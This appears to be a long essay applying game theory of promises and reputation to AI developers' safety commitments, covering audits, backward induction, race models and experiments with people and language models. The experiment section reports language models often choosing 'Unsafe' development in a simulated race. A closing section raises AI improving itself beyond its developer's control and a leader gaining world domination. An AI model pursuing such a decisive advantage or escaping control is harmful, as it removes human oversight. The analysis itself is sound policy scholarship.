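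A single bad result hardly affects an excellent reputation. Suppose a careful firm's products fail 10% of the time and a careless firm's fail 40% of the time. A customer who thinks a firm equally likely to be careful or careless will, after one failure, think there is only a 20% chance that it is careful. A customer who was 99.9% sure that it was careful will still be 99.6% sure. An ordinary firm with an excellent reputation can therefore be careless once with almost no damage to that reputation. But it faces the same temptation repeatedly, and the failures accumulate until customers recognise what kind of firm it is. If they could see its conduct perfectly, they would recognise this after one lapse, and the fear of being found out could keep the firm careful indefinitely.

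This is compatible with what Fudenberg and colleagues found about errors in the record. Their result concerns what a patient firm can expect to earn from the start, and such a firm may be trusted for a long time before its reputation fades. The theorem doesn't specify how long. AI developers have been making safety promises for only a few years, so they may still be in the period when a good record is worth building.

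In the working-paper version, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) suggest that a reputation lasts only if something keeps renewing people's doubts about whom they are dealing with. A change of management might do this. Customers who aren't sure the new managers resemble the old ones will take each failure more seriously, which gives the managers a reason to be careful.

### Can anyone tell whether AI developers kept their word?

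Breaches are hard to spot when a developer makes vague promises and can revise and grade its own safety framework. Outsiders may not yet know what its newest models can do.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check from the outside whether companies had kept one set of promises. Fifteen companies made eight commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft, and reporting publicly on what models can and can't do. Wang and colleagues turned the wording of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every question, and the whole team settled disagreements.

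OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). The average was 53%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where at least ten of the sixteen scored zero. The average there was either 17% or 23%, because the paper gives two conflicting scores for Palantir.

A score of zero means the researchers found too little public evidence, so it doesn't show that a company broke its promise. The companies had promised to publish only some of this information, and a company that describes its security in detail may weaken it. High scores can also mislead. The average for watermarking and similar ways of labelling AI content was 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or images got full marks. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety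 organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scorers' difficulties are better evidence about detection than their scores. The two researchers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their 480 judgements, and the vague wording of the commitments was a major cause. Nobody had set up a way to monitor compliance, and some companies claimed to have complied on grounds the researchers rejected. Salesforce, for example, took credit for rewarding outsiders who report security flaws, but did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems. If researchers who reviewed hundreds of documents often can't tell a broken promise from one that was kept but not documented, customers have little chance of doing so, and q is probably low for promises like these.

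Wang and colleagues recommend precise wording and regular public reports on compliance. They praise Anthropic for publishing a page that lists its actions alongside its commitments. The website AI Lab Watch also lists AI companies' commitments. Such lists make promises easier to find, but someone independent still has to check whether the company kept them.

### Merchant judges and outside auditors

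Medieval merchants had a similar problem. At the Champagne fairs, a centre of European trade in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, a trader could sell poor goods and leave before the buyer noticed. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) argue that reputation can keep traders honest even if the same two traders rarely meet, provided everyone knows who has cheated. But in a large community, it would cost too much to keep everyone informed about every deal.

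Their solution is a private judge who keeps records. Before a deal, a merchant pays the judge to find out whether the other trader has a bad record. Only merchants who have made this enquiry can bring a complaint if the deal goes wrong. A trader who loses the case must pay compensation, and if he refuses, later enquirers learn of it and stop dealing with him. The judge doesn't need the power to seize goods or imprison anyone. Merchants consult the records to protect themselves, which also keeps the boycott of cheats going.

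A judge can abuse this position by threatening to damage an honest trader's reputation unless he pays a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that the system can survive some such threats, and Vanderschraaf cites later work showing that it can also survive occasional mistakes. But Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public rather than private institutions enforced contracts at the fairs. The model shows how a body that records breaches could work without state backing, but the fairs may not be an example of one.

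Outside auditors could serve as the judge for AI developers. The September 2026 accord with the White House includes a promise of outside audits, and by the end of 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements that allowed the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, to examine their models directly. But an audit protects a promise through reputation only if the people who could withdraw their trust learn what it found. Suppose an auditor catches 60% of breaches, but only a quarter of those become public. Then q is 0.15, and the developer in the running example still breaks its promise. If the auditor published everything it found, q would be 0.6 and the threshold would fall to 0.87, so the developer would keep its promise.

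Customers also need a reason to look at the findings. The merchants had one, because they could not bring a complaint unless they had first consulted the judge. Governments and insurers could give AI customers a similar reason, for instance by refusing to cover losses from a model if the customer has not checked its developer's audit record.

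## Is there a last round?

Suppose the future is valuable enough and everyone sees every breach, but the relationship will end on a known date. For instance, a government hires the developer in the running example for exactly 20 quarters. Each quarter, the developer can gain 4 by skipping the outside tests it promised.

If the government simply trusted the developer until it saw a breach, it would get 15 quarters of honest testing and then a breach in the sixteenth. Only four quarters would be left after that, and, as in the earlier example, the developer would be deterred only by the prospect of losing at least five quarters of trust.

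But the government can do the same calculation. It expects a breach in every quarter from quarter 16 on, so it plans to stop trusting the developer at that point. The developer then has no trust to lose after quarter 15, so it will skip the tests in quarter 15 as well. The government foresees this too, and the same reasoning applies to quarter 14, quarter 13 and so on back to the first. The government therefore never trusts the developer, although both would have gained from 15 good quarters. Game theorists call this way of solving a game, from its last round to its first, backward induction.

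### The chain-store paradox

The economist Reinhard Selten made the problem famous in 1978 with a story about threats. A chain store has branches in 20 towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. The store keeps its monopoly profit if the rival stays out. If the rival enters, the store can either share the market or start a price war that hurts them both. Fighting the first few rivals to frighten off the rest seems like the obvious strategy.

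Backward induction gives the opposite answer. In the twentieth town there is no later rival to deter, so the store will share the market, and the rival enters. Since the twentieth rival will enter whatever happens, the store gains nothing by fighting the nineteenth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Selten called this a paradox because he expected well-informed people not to follow the theory. The store's threat is like a promise because carrying it out requires a sacrifice at the time and brings a benefit only by influencing people who act later.

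Rasmusen points out that the chain-store game has another equilibrium, in which the store would always fight and no rival ever enters, although it rests on a threat the store would not carry out. The result is even stronger in the prisoner's dilemma. If Claudia and Laura know how many dealings they will have, neither performs even once in any equilibrium.

An uncertain end date does not always remove the last round. Rasmusen distinguishes a constant chance of ending, which creates no last round, from an end that will come at some unknown time before a fixed limit. A contract that the government may cancel in any quarter, but that cannot run beyond 2030, has a last possible quarter, and backward induction can start from there. The same is true of an end caused by a technological breakthrough, if everybody is sure the breakthrough will come by a certain year.

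### A one per cent chance of honesty

In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) traced the paradox to the assumption that the rivals are certain of the store's payoffs. They supposed instead that the rivals think there is a small chance that the store enjoys price wars and will always fight. An ordinary store then has a reason to fight too, because sharing the market even once would reveal that it is ordinary, and every later rival would enter.

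The same mathematics applies to promises. Suppose promisees rely on a promise only if they think the promisor is at least 50% likely to keep it. At the start, they believe there is a 1% chance that the promisor is a commitment type, which keeps every promise, and a 99% chance that it is an opportunist, which keeps a promise only when doing so benefits it over the rest of the game. If an opportunist breaks a promise, promisees learn its type and never trust it again.

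In the last round an opportunist will certainly cheat, so promisees need to believe there is at least a 1/2 chance that the promisor is the commitment type. With two rounds left, counting the present one, a belief of 1/4 is enough. The opportunist will perform just often enough to bring the overall chance of performance to 1/2. Since a commitment type is certain to perform, seeing the promisor perform doubles the promisees' belief to 1/2. By the same reasoning, they need a belief of 1/8 with three rounds left, 1/16 with four, and 0.5ⁿ with n. With seven rounds left they need about 0.8%, which is less than the 1% they started with, so they trust the promisor.

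An opportunist always keeps its promise while eight or more rounds remain. With seven left, it cheats about 36% of the time. Each time it keeps its promise from then on, its reputation for honesty rises, from 1/64 with six rounds left to 1/2 in the last round. Only the last seven rounds are unsafe, whether the game has 20 rounds or 2,000.

The length of the unsafe period depends heavily on how much assurance promisees want. The table gives the number of rounds that must remain for them to trust the promisor.

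| Starting belief in a commitment type | Promisees need a 50% chance of performance | Promisees need a 90% chance of performance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 22 |
| 1% | 7 | 44 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 66 |

Someone buying office software might accept a 50% chance that its maker will keep its promise, but someone relying on a safeguard against a disaster would want a much higher chance. A promisee who requires 90% and starts with a belief of 1% will trust the developer only if at least 44 rounds remain, or 11 years if each round is a quarter. The government with its 20-quarter contract would therefore never trust the developer.

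Patience is still necessary even when people believe that some promisors are honest. Kreps and Wilson find that a store that cares too little about the future gives way to the first rival, however long the game. For promises, the critical value of δ is again g/(g + 1), and an opportunist below it would cheat at the first opportunity.

At the same time, Milgrom and Roberts reached a similar conclusion about price wars in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982). The four economists then applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982). They assume a small chance that one player can only play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. They prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that does not depend on the length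 of the game. For Claudia and Laura, a 1% chance of tit-for-tat guarantees that the player who might be limited to it will follow it while more than 802 rounds remain. That is far more than seven, but Kreps and colleagues say their limits are looser than necessary.

The kind of honesty matters. If Laura might be someone who keeps her word no matter what Claudia does, Claudia has no reason to treat her well, and the game unravels as before. Tit-for-tat works because it rewards good treatment, so a tit-for-tat player is closer to Gauthier's constrained maximizer than to someone who keeps her word unconditionally. An unconditional promise-keeper is enough when customers only have to decide whether to rely on it.

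### How much a reputation is worth

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved a more general result for that setting in 1989. Suppose each customer cares only about the current round, and customers give some probability, however small, to a commitment type that always follows the policy the promisor would most like to bind itself to. Then a patient enough promisor earns, in every equilibrium, almost as much as if it could bind itself.

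The reason is that the run of surprises Mailath and Samuelson describe cannot go on for long. Suppose customers start with a 1% belief in the commitment type and trust the firm only if they think it is at least 50% likely to perform. Each time they distrust it and it performs anyway, their belief more than doubles. After six such surprises it is above 64%, so a seventh is impossible. In the worst case, all six come at the start. If the developer in the running example earned nothing in those six quarters, it would still get about 78% of the value of being trusted from the beginning, and a more patient developer would get closer to 100%.

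The result holds only if customers can see the promisor perform even when they have not relied on it. If nobody signs a contract until the developer has proved itself, and it can prove itself only under a contract, customers see nothing that surprises them and their distrust can last. The result also assumes that customers don't plan ahead. A government that expects to deal with the same developer for decades may hold back to get better terms, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply.

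### Does reputation borrow from disposition?

These results show that reputation can work even when a game has a known last round, but they pose a problem for the redundancy claim, for the same reason as the earlier model of a firm and its customers. If promisees are certain that they face an opportunist, and everybody knows this, they never trust it in a game with a known end, whereas if they think there is a 1% chance that it is honest, they trust it in nearly every round of a long game.

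In the basic models, people believe in honest promisors only if some exist, because beliefs match the true odds. If promisees think a promisor has a 1% chance of being honest, then one promisor in a hundred really is. If none were, promisees who kept records would eventually notice that promisors always cheat at the end.

Reputation can work in these models with even less than a 1% belief. Kreps and Wilson report Paul Milgrom's observation that the store can deter its rivals even if all of them know that it dislikes price wars, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. Kreps and colleagues extend this to the prisoner's dilemma. Laura may pretend to be a tit-for-tat player even though she knows that Claudia is not fooled, and Claudia may play along because she thinks Laura might not know this. Both benefit from the pretence. Honesty may be almost entirely imaginary here, but it cannot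 disappear altogether, because the pretence works only if somebody might think that somebody else takes it seriously.

The models also don't specify which dispositions people find believable. Kreps and Wilson suspected that an analyst could get almost any result by choosing the right small doubt, and remarked that "nothing in the theory of games" helps with that choice. Fudenberg and Maskin later proved something close to this for long games with a fixed end. So a promisee who uses these models needs other evidence about what kinds of promisor there are.

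Weinstein and Yildiz (2012), in *Reputation Without Commitment in Finitely-Repeated Games*, offer a more ambitious defence of reputation by showing that commitment types can emerge from uncertainty about payoffs. For any commitment type, such as a tit-for-tat player, they construct a "twin" that is free to do anything and tries to maximise the sum of its payoffs. The twin is unsure what those payoffs are. It thinks its plan will matter only if it meets one of a few rare kinds of opponent, and given its beliefs about them, its only reasonable plan is to play tit-for-tat. Ordinary players see the same chance of meeting tit-for-tat as they would if some players were committed to it, so they behave in the same way, and records of play could not show which of the two models was true.

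Weinstein and Yildiz describe two limits of their construction. They assume that players are unsure of their own payoffs, and they leave open how much of the construction still works if all players know their own. The construction also needs large differences in payoffs. If everyone knows that the payoffs are close to those of an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and there are no true commitment types, both players defect in every round, however many rounds the game has.

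In the simplest case, this only renames disposition and leaves it in the explanation. To say that a promisor enjoys keeping its word is to describe an honest character in terms of payoffs, and Kreps and Wilson's store that enjoys fighting is the same kind of case. The twin is harder to dismiss as a renamed disposition, because it plays tit-for-tat for what it expects to gain and so never acts against its own interest as it sees it.

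The twin therefore supports the justificatory version of the redundancy claim, because it shows that a reputation model need not contain anyone who knowingly takes the action with the lower payoff. It gives much less support to the explanatory version. A promisee still has to believe that some promisors will perform in the last round, when nothing she can see rewards them for it. It makes no difference to her whether they do so from honesty or from intricate beliefs about their payoffs. Honesty is also the simpler guess about real people's motives, and Weinstein and Yildiz offer no evidence that anyone reasons like the twin.

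A defender of reputation has a better argument if the players are uncertain when their dealings will end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* proves that cooperation becomes possible again when the number of rounds falls even slightly short of common knowledge. Nobody in this model needs to be honest, or even to seem honest. Claudia and Laura may each have a good idea of when their dealings will stop, but backward induction also requires each to be sure what the other knows, what the other thinks she knows, and so on. Few real relationships meet that standard. But the proof allows almost any outcome, including continued distrust, so, like the folk theorem, it doesn't explain why the players would reach the equilibrium with trust.

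### What people do near the end

Experimenters have tested these ideas by paying people to play prisoner's dilemmas with a known number of rounds. The players usually make no promises, so the results bear on cooperation in general. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the 1982 model directly and found that it predicted behaviour well. But results differed on how experience changes play. Andreoni and Miller's players first defected later in the game as they gained experience, while those in an earlier experiment by Selten and Rolf Stoecker defected sooner, as backward induction would suggest.

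Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed the raw data from five experiments with 340 players and then ran a new experiment. In two-round games, hardly anyone cooperated in the first round. In four-round games, few players did, and the number fell with experience. In games of eight or ten rounds, first-round cooperation rose as people played more games.

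Embrey and colleagues think the value of cooperating matters more to whether people cooperate than any inability to reason backwards through ten rounds. They measure this value by how confident a player must be that her partner will return cooperation before offering it is worthwhile. With the payoffs in the game between Claudia and Laura, a player would have to be certain in a two-round game, but a one-in-three chance is enough in a four-round game and one in nine in a ten-round game. In their new experiment, they changed the number of rounds while keeping this value the same, and first-round cooperation hardly changed.

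They also explain the conflicting findings about experience. Beginners switch between cooperating and defecting. After some practice they settle on cooperating with a cooperative partner until a certain round and then defecting, which at first makes early defections rarer. Once most players do this, the round in which they first defect gradually moves earlier from game to game, through a slow process of backward induction. Simulations based on the players' learning suggest that where conditions favour cooperation, a fair amount of it could survive even after long experience.

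Laboratory sessions last only an hour or two, which is too short to show where the process ends. In August 2015, a group of Americans and Canadians played ten-round games online on 20 consecutive weekdays, 20 games a day, with anonymous partners drawn at random. Their payoffs had the same proportions as Claudia's and Laura's. For about a week the first defection came earlier and earlier, as in the laboratory, and then its timing stopped changing. Of the 94 people who finished, 36 played at least 80% of their games by cooperating through the last round as long as their partner did. These 36 earned less than the others every day after the first.

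This is hard to explain by reputation alone. The players could not identify one another, each game with a partner ended after the tenth round, and by the end they had played hundreds of games, so they can't have misunderstood the rules. Some may have hoped to keep the whole group cooperative, since they could guess that they would meet the same people again. The stakes were also small, about $4.50 a session, and people who gave up a few cents to be decent might not give up a large sum. Even so, nearly 40% is far above the 1% in the worked example. The other players' behaviour also fits the 1982 models well. They cooperated for most of each game and defected near the end, which was profitable because so many of their partners were sincere.

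### A name that outlives its owners

The organisers of these experiments set a last round, but a company need not have one, even though everyone who works there will eventually leave. Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, separated the identity that holds a reputation from the people who act under it. A shopkeeper who retires next month has little reason to treat customers well to win their future business. But if she can sell the shop with its name, she still has a reason to treat them well, because a buyer will pay more for a name that customers trust.

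Suppose the owner of the developer in the running example plans to leave after this quarter. Skipping the tests would gain her 4. If customers trust the company's name, their future trust is worth about 24 to a buyer as patient as she is. She will therefore keep the promise as long as she can sell the name for more than 4, a sixth of its value. The buyer then has the same reason to keep promises as she had, including the prospect of selling the name. Similarly, an investor who plans to sell shares next week cares about the company's reputation in ten years if next week's buyers will care about it.

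The remedy works only if no buyer is known to be the last. If everyone knew that the tenth owner would be the last, customers would expect that owner to cheat, so the name would be worthless to that owner and the ninth could not sell it. The unravelling would then run back through the earlier owners, as it did through the quarters of the government's contract. It can also return when a company is running out of money, because the company may have no buyer for its name and so no reason to protect it. With β at 0.97 and g at 4, the developer breaks its promise once the chance that it will collapse within the quarter exceeds about 18%.

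Slow detection causes a different failure. If it takes two years to discover a breach, the owner can skip the tests, sell the name at its full price and leave the buyer with the damage. A careful buyer would investigate the company's conduct before paying, or offer less for the name. A lower offer protects the buyer but gives the seller less reason to behave well.

The person who decides whether a large company keeps a promise often has little stake in the company's reputation. An executive who expects to leave soon, and whose bonus depends on launching a model by December, faces a last round even if the company does not. Paying the executive in shares that cannot be sold for several years would help, provided that the share price would fall after a breach.

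Selling a name also separates a good record from the character of the people who earned it. The new owners may be opportunists who bought the name because customers trusted it. They will look after it if they are patient, for the reasons Kreps gave, but if they need money quickly they may use up that trust in a few quarters, and customers who did not notice the sale will have no warning.

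## Does a race make the prize larger than the future?

So far we have assumed that the gain from breach (g) and the chance of an ending (h) stay the same from quarter to quarter. A race towards much more capable AI could raise both. A developer that skips a promised test might release its model before a rival does and keep the customers it wins for years, which raises g. A race also makes the developer's dealings with the people it made promises to more likely to end soon, which raises h. A rival may drive the developer out of business, a disaster may shut down the whole industry, or the developer may win so completely that it no longer needs anyone's trust.

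Suppose h rises from 1% to 10% a quarter for the developer in the running example. Its δ falls from 0.96 to about 0.87, and its future trust is worth about 7 quarters instead of 24. If g also rises from 4 to 20, the threshold for δ is 0.95, so the developer breaks its promise even if everyone sees every breach. The table gives the lowest chance of detection at which it would still keep its promise.

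| | Breach gains 4 quarters of trust | Breach gains 20 quarters of trust |
|---|---|---|
| **1% chance of an ending each quarter** | 17% | 83% |
| **10% chance of an ending each quarter** | 58% | No chance is high enough |

If only one of these changes happens, reputation can still protect the promise, but only if outsiders detect most breaches. That is doubtful for promises as vague as those developers made to the White House in 2023.

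*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) argues that competition among a few leading developers should make the future count for more, because members of a small group are almost certain to deal with each other again. The paper compares them to diamond dealers, who have long relied on reputation. But no diamond dealer could take over the whole trade with a single deal, and some people expect the winner of an AI race to do something like that.

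The calculation also assumes that h is the same whether or not the developer keeps its promise, but skipping a safety test may make a disaster more likely. If the developer's whole business is worth 400 quarters of trust, an extra 1% chance of losing it is an expected loss of 4 quarters, which cancels the gain from skipping the test. This deterrent works even if nobody would find out about the breach.

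### Early models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) presents an early model of an AI race, in which developers make a single decision and may sacrifice safety to finish first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) discusses competition and responsible development without a formal model.

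Kapelko describes a later model by Tan (2025) in which fear of disaster does nothing to slow the race. Suppose a new AI system is worth 15 and has an 80% chance of being safe. The firm that deploys it first pays 4. If the system is safe, that firm gets three quarters of its value and the other gets the rest. If it is unsafe, each firm loses 40. The leader can expect 9 − 8 − 4 = −3, and the follower 3 − 8 = −5. Both would be better off if nobody deployed the system, but each would rather lead than follow. The expected loss of 8 doesn't affect that choice, because a firm bears it whether it leads or follows. With the other numbers unchanged, firms race at a loss whenever the system is worth between 10 and 20, a range Tan calls the Suicide Region.

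### Two firms and a safety threshold

A firm in Tan's model cannot reduce the danger by holding back, because the other firm will deploy anyway. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can adjust their speed at any time and respond to each other. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety research advances at a fixed speed s, between 0 and 1, and sets a capability threshold. AI at or below that threshold carries no risk of disaster.

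Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The risk may grow as that firm moves further ahead of safety research. Even during a pause, the risk remains until safety research catches up.

A firm's profits grow at rate a as its own capability rises and shrink at a slower rate, b, as its rival's capability rises. If both firms race, their profits grow at a − b until a disaster strikes. They can avoid all risk by pacing, or advancing together along the threshold at speed s. The result depends on the effective hazard, H, the constant rate of disaster that would make endless racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual risk.

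| Effective hazard | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| H below (1 − s)(a − b) | Race, but not pace for ever |
| H from (1 − s)(a − b) to (1 − s)a | Either race or pace |
| H above (1 − s)a | Pace, but not race regardless of the situation |

These equilibria assume that firms respond only to current capabilities and the current safety threshold.

Each cut-off for the hazard is the profit growth that a firm gives up by slowing down. When both firms pace instead of racing, each loses (1 − s)(a − b) of its profit growth. If the hazard is lower than that, both prefer to race. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses more, (1 − s)a, because its rival's progress doesn't slow. Between the two cut-offs, both firms would gain by pacing together, but neither would gain by slowing down alone.

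Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a = 2, b = 1, s = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3. The cut-offs are then 0.5 and 1, and they set the risk so that H is 0.9. If the two firms are level on the threshold, each gets 0.40 from pacing forever and about 0.345 from racing, as a multiple of its current rate of profit. If one firm has a small lead and its rival will race whatever happens, the leader races too. It gets 0.3448 by racing from the start, compared with 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival draws level and then racing again.

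Firms in this model hold back because they fear a disaster that would hurt them too, and because they expect their rival to hold back if they do, so they don't need a disposition to keep their word. They don't need a reputation for honesty either, since firms that respond only to current capabilities ignore who has broken promises.

Promises could still be useful between the cut-offs, where the firms, like the parties in the folk theorem, might end up either racing or pacing. A public promise to pace could help each firm expect the other to slow down. Below the lower cut-off, the promise would be empty, because each firm would do better by racing whatever its rival did.

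Patience matters less here than for reputation. If the risk is the same at any distance beyond the threshold, the discount rate has no effect on the cut-offs or the hazard. If the risk grows with distance, patient firms are more inclined to pace, because the greatest danger comes later in the race. Faster safety research also favours pacing, because firms give up less growth by waiting for it.

The model is less reassuring for the public than for the firms. A disaster costs the firms only their profits, so they may race at a level of risk that nobody else would accept. Fudenberg and Koh also show that, for some parameter values, both firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. And if safety research is far behind when the game begins, the leader may race forever, even where pacing would be possible from a better starting point.

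### Progress that rivals cannot see

A developer's most capable model is often unreleased. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed delay before a firm's new capabilities become visible and begin to affect profits and risk. A firm that secretly stops pacing can then race for the whole delay before its rival responds, which gives it a lead that it keeps even after the rival starts racing too.

Below the lower cut-off, firms will not pace, however short the delay. At or above the upper cut-off, the risk is enough to make them pace, however long the delay. Between the cut-offs, if the risk never rises too high, they can sustain pacing only up to a certain delay. If the rate of disaster beyond the threshold is a constant 0.9 and the other numbers are as before, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum delay of about 0.61, where 1 is the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability.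 A firm that cheated for that long would gain a lead that made its profits about 36% higher than if its rival had kept level.

A firm can therefore benefit from letting outsiders see its unreleased work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest evaluators who work inside the company, such as staff from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a law that would require something similar. Rivals would then learn that a developer was speeding up while they still had time to respond, which an audit after release would not allow.

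### The calls to slow down

Fudenberg and Koh wrote their paper in response to events earlier the same month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up, and warned that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom. Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the essay's general direction, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

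A developer's refusal to slow down on its own would not show whether it sincerely wants a slowdown. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that they were only seeking regulation that suited them, or trying to influence an election. But in Fudenberg and Koh's worked case, a firm that would gladly slow down if its rival did too still does better by racing than by slowing down alone, so it would refuse just as an insincere firm would.

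Amodei also wrote that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China as well as between firms. If so, American developers who reached an agreement among themselves would still face a rival that might race.

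This became a point of dispute after Amodei published a second essay in November. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead allows. He wants developers to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then to seek an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. If Lifland is right, American companies could not keep a promise to slow down for long enough to make the risk very small unless China made a matching promise.

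In the second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei also argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems. Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves this out, because it assumes that safety research advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. If developers can speed it up, a promise to spend more on safety could make pacing easier to sustain, as well as making their systems safer.

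### People playing at a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave under this kind of pressure. Of 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company competing with one other, and in every round both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The table shows what a player earned in each round.

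| | Rival chose Safe | Rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chose Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chose Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so games lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100, and tied players shared it. However, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback depended on how often that player had chosen Unsafe, with a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% in different versions of the game.

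The prize far outweighs the payments for each round. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, each gets 9 plus half the prize, or 59. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins the whole prize if the other doesn't respond in time. Even in the riskiest version, her chance of a setback is only 10%, so she can expect about 99. The gain of about 40 equals the payments from 40 rounds of mutual safety, in a game that lasts about nine.

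Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either. Players behaved differently in the 10% version, which was added later, but the paper is inconsistent about whether they took more risks or fewer.

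The main findings come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned. In one, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The association was weaker in the planned analysis and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. If the players had promised each other to be safe, this response to a rival would look like what Kavka called a defensive violation.

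The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, those ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again.

The experiment is weak evidence about whether companies keep their word. The players made no promises, had no reputation to protect after the game, and risked only their own winnings. Managers, lawyers and investors also influence a company's choices. The most useful finding for a promisee is that players copied a rival's risky choice, which suggests that one developer's breach could weaken other developers' promises.

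### Language models playing the same game

A month later, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the game. It compared 60 records of play from each model, 420 in all, with the 340 human records. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

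Models with similar averages could still play differently. The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do, while the gap between the players best predicted what GPT-5-nano would do. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. But when the instructions described its company's executive as a keen risk-taker, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last.

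It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a round changed the players' positions only 22% of the time. These results would matter if developers let such models decide how fast to work, but they are not evidence about the people who make those decisions now.

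### Is there a finish line?

The experiments gave a prize to whoever was ahead at the end, but a real race may have no such end point. People who think it does usually mean that someone will gain what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. One argument for expecting this is that AI systems could take over AI research and improve themselves so quickly that a small lead becomes enormous. A winner with that much power would be in the same position as the Foole's usurper.

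Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that winning would bring such power. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most capable people at every kind of mental work.) An advanced system might let the leader dominate rivals who were far behind, but not those close behind. Rivals could catch up by stealing the leader's model or training their own on its outputs, and a government that feared defeat could sabotage or even attack the leader's data centers. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the developer might lose control of it, and then no human would have won the race.

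Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma between two nations. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then reduce the payoff for racing together to 1, because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone to 3, because winning may not bring domination. With these payoffs, a nation gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, so they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

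But a nation with these payoffs still never does worse by racing. It gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races, so any doubt about whether the rival will hold back makes racing the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a nation that races makes its rival more likely to race too. This is plausible, but restraint then depends on whether each side can see what the other is doing and respond in time, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

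Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading companies and countries, and many developers published their models' weights. These observations count more against a race between nations than against one between companies, which can compete fiercely for customers without government help.

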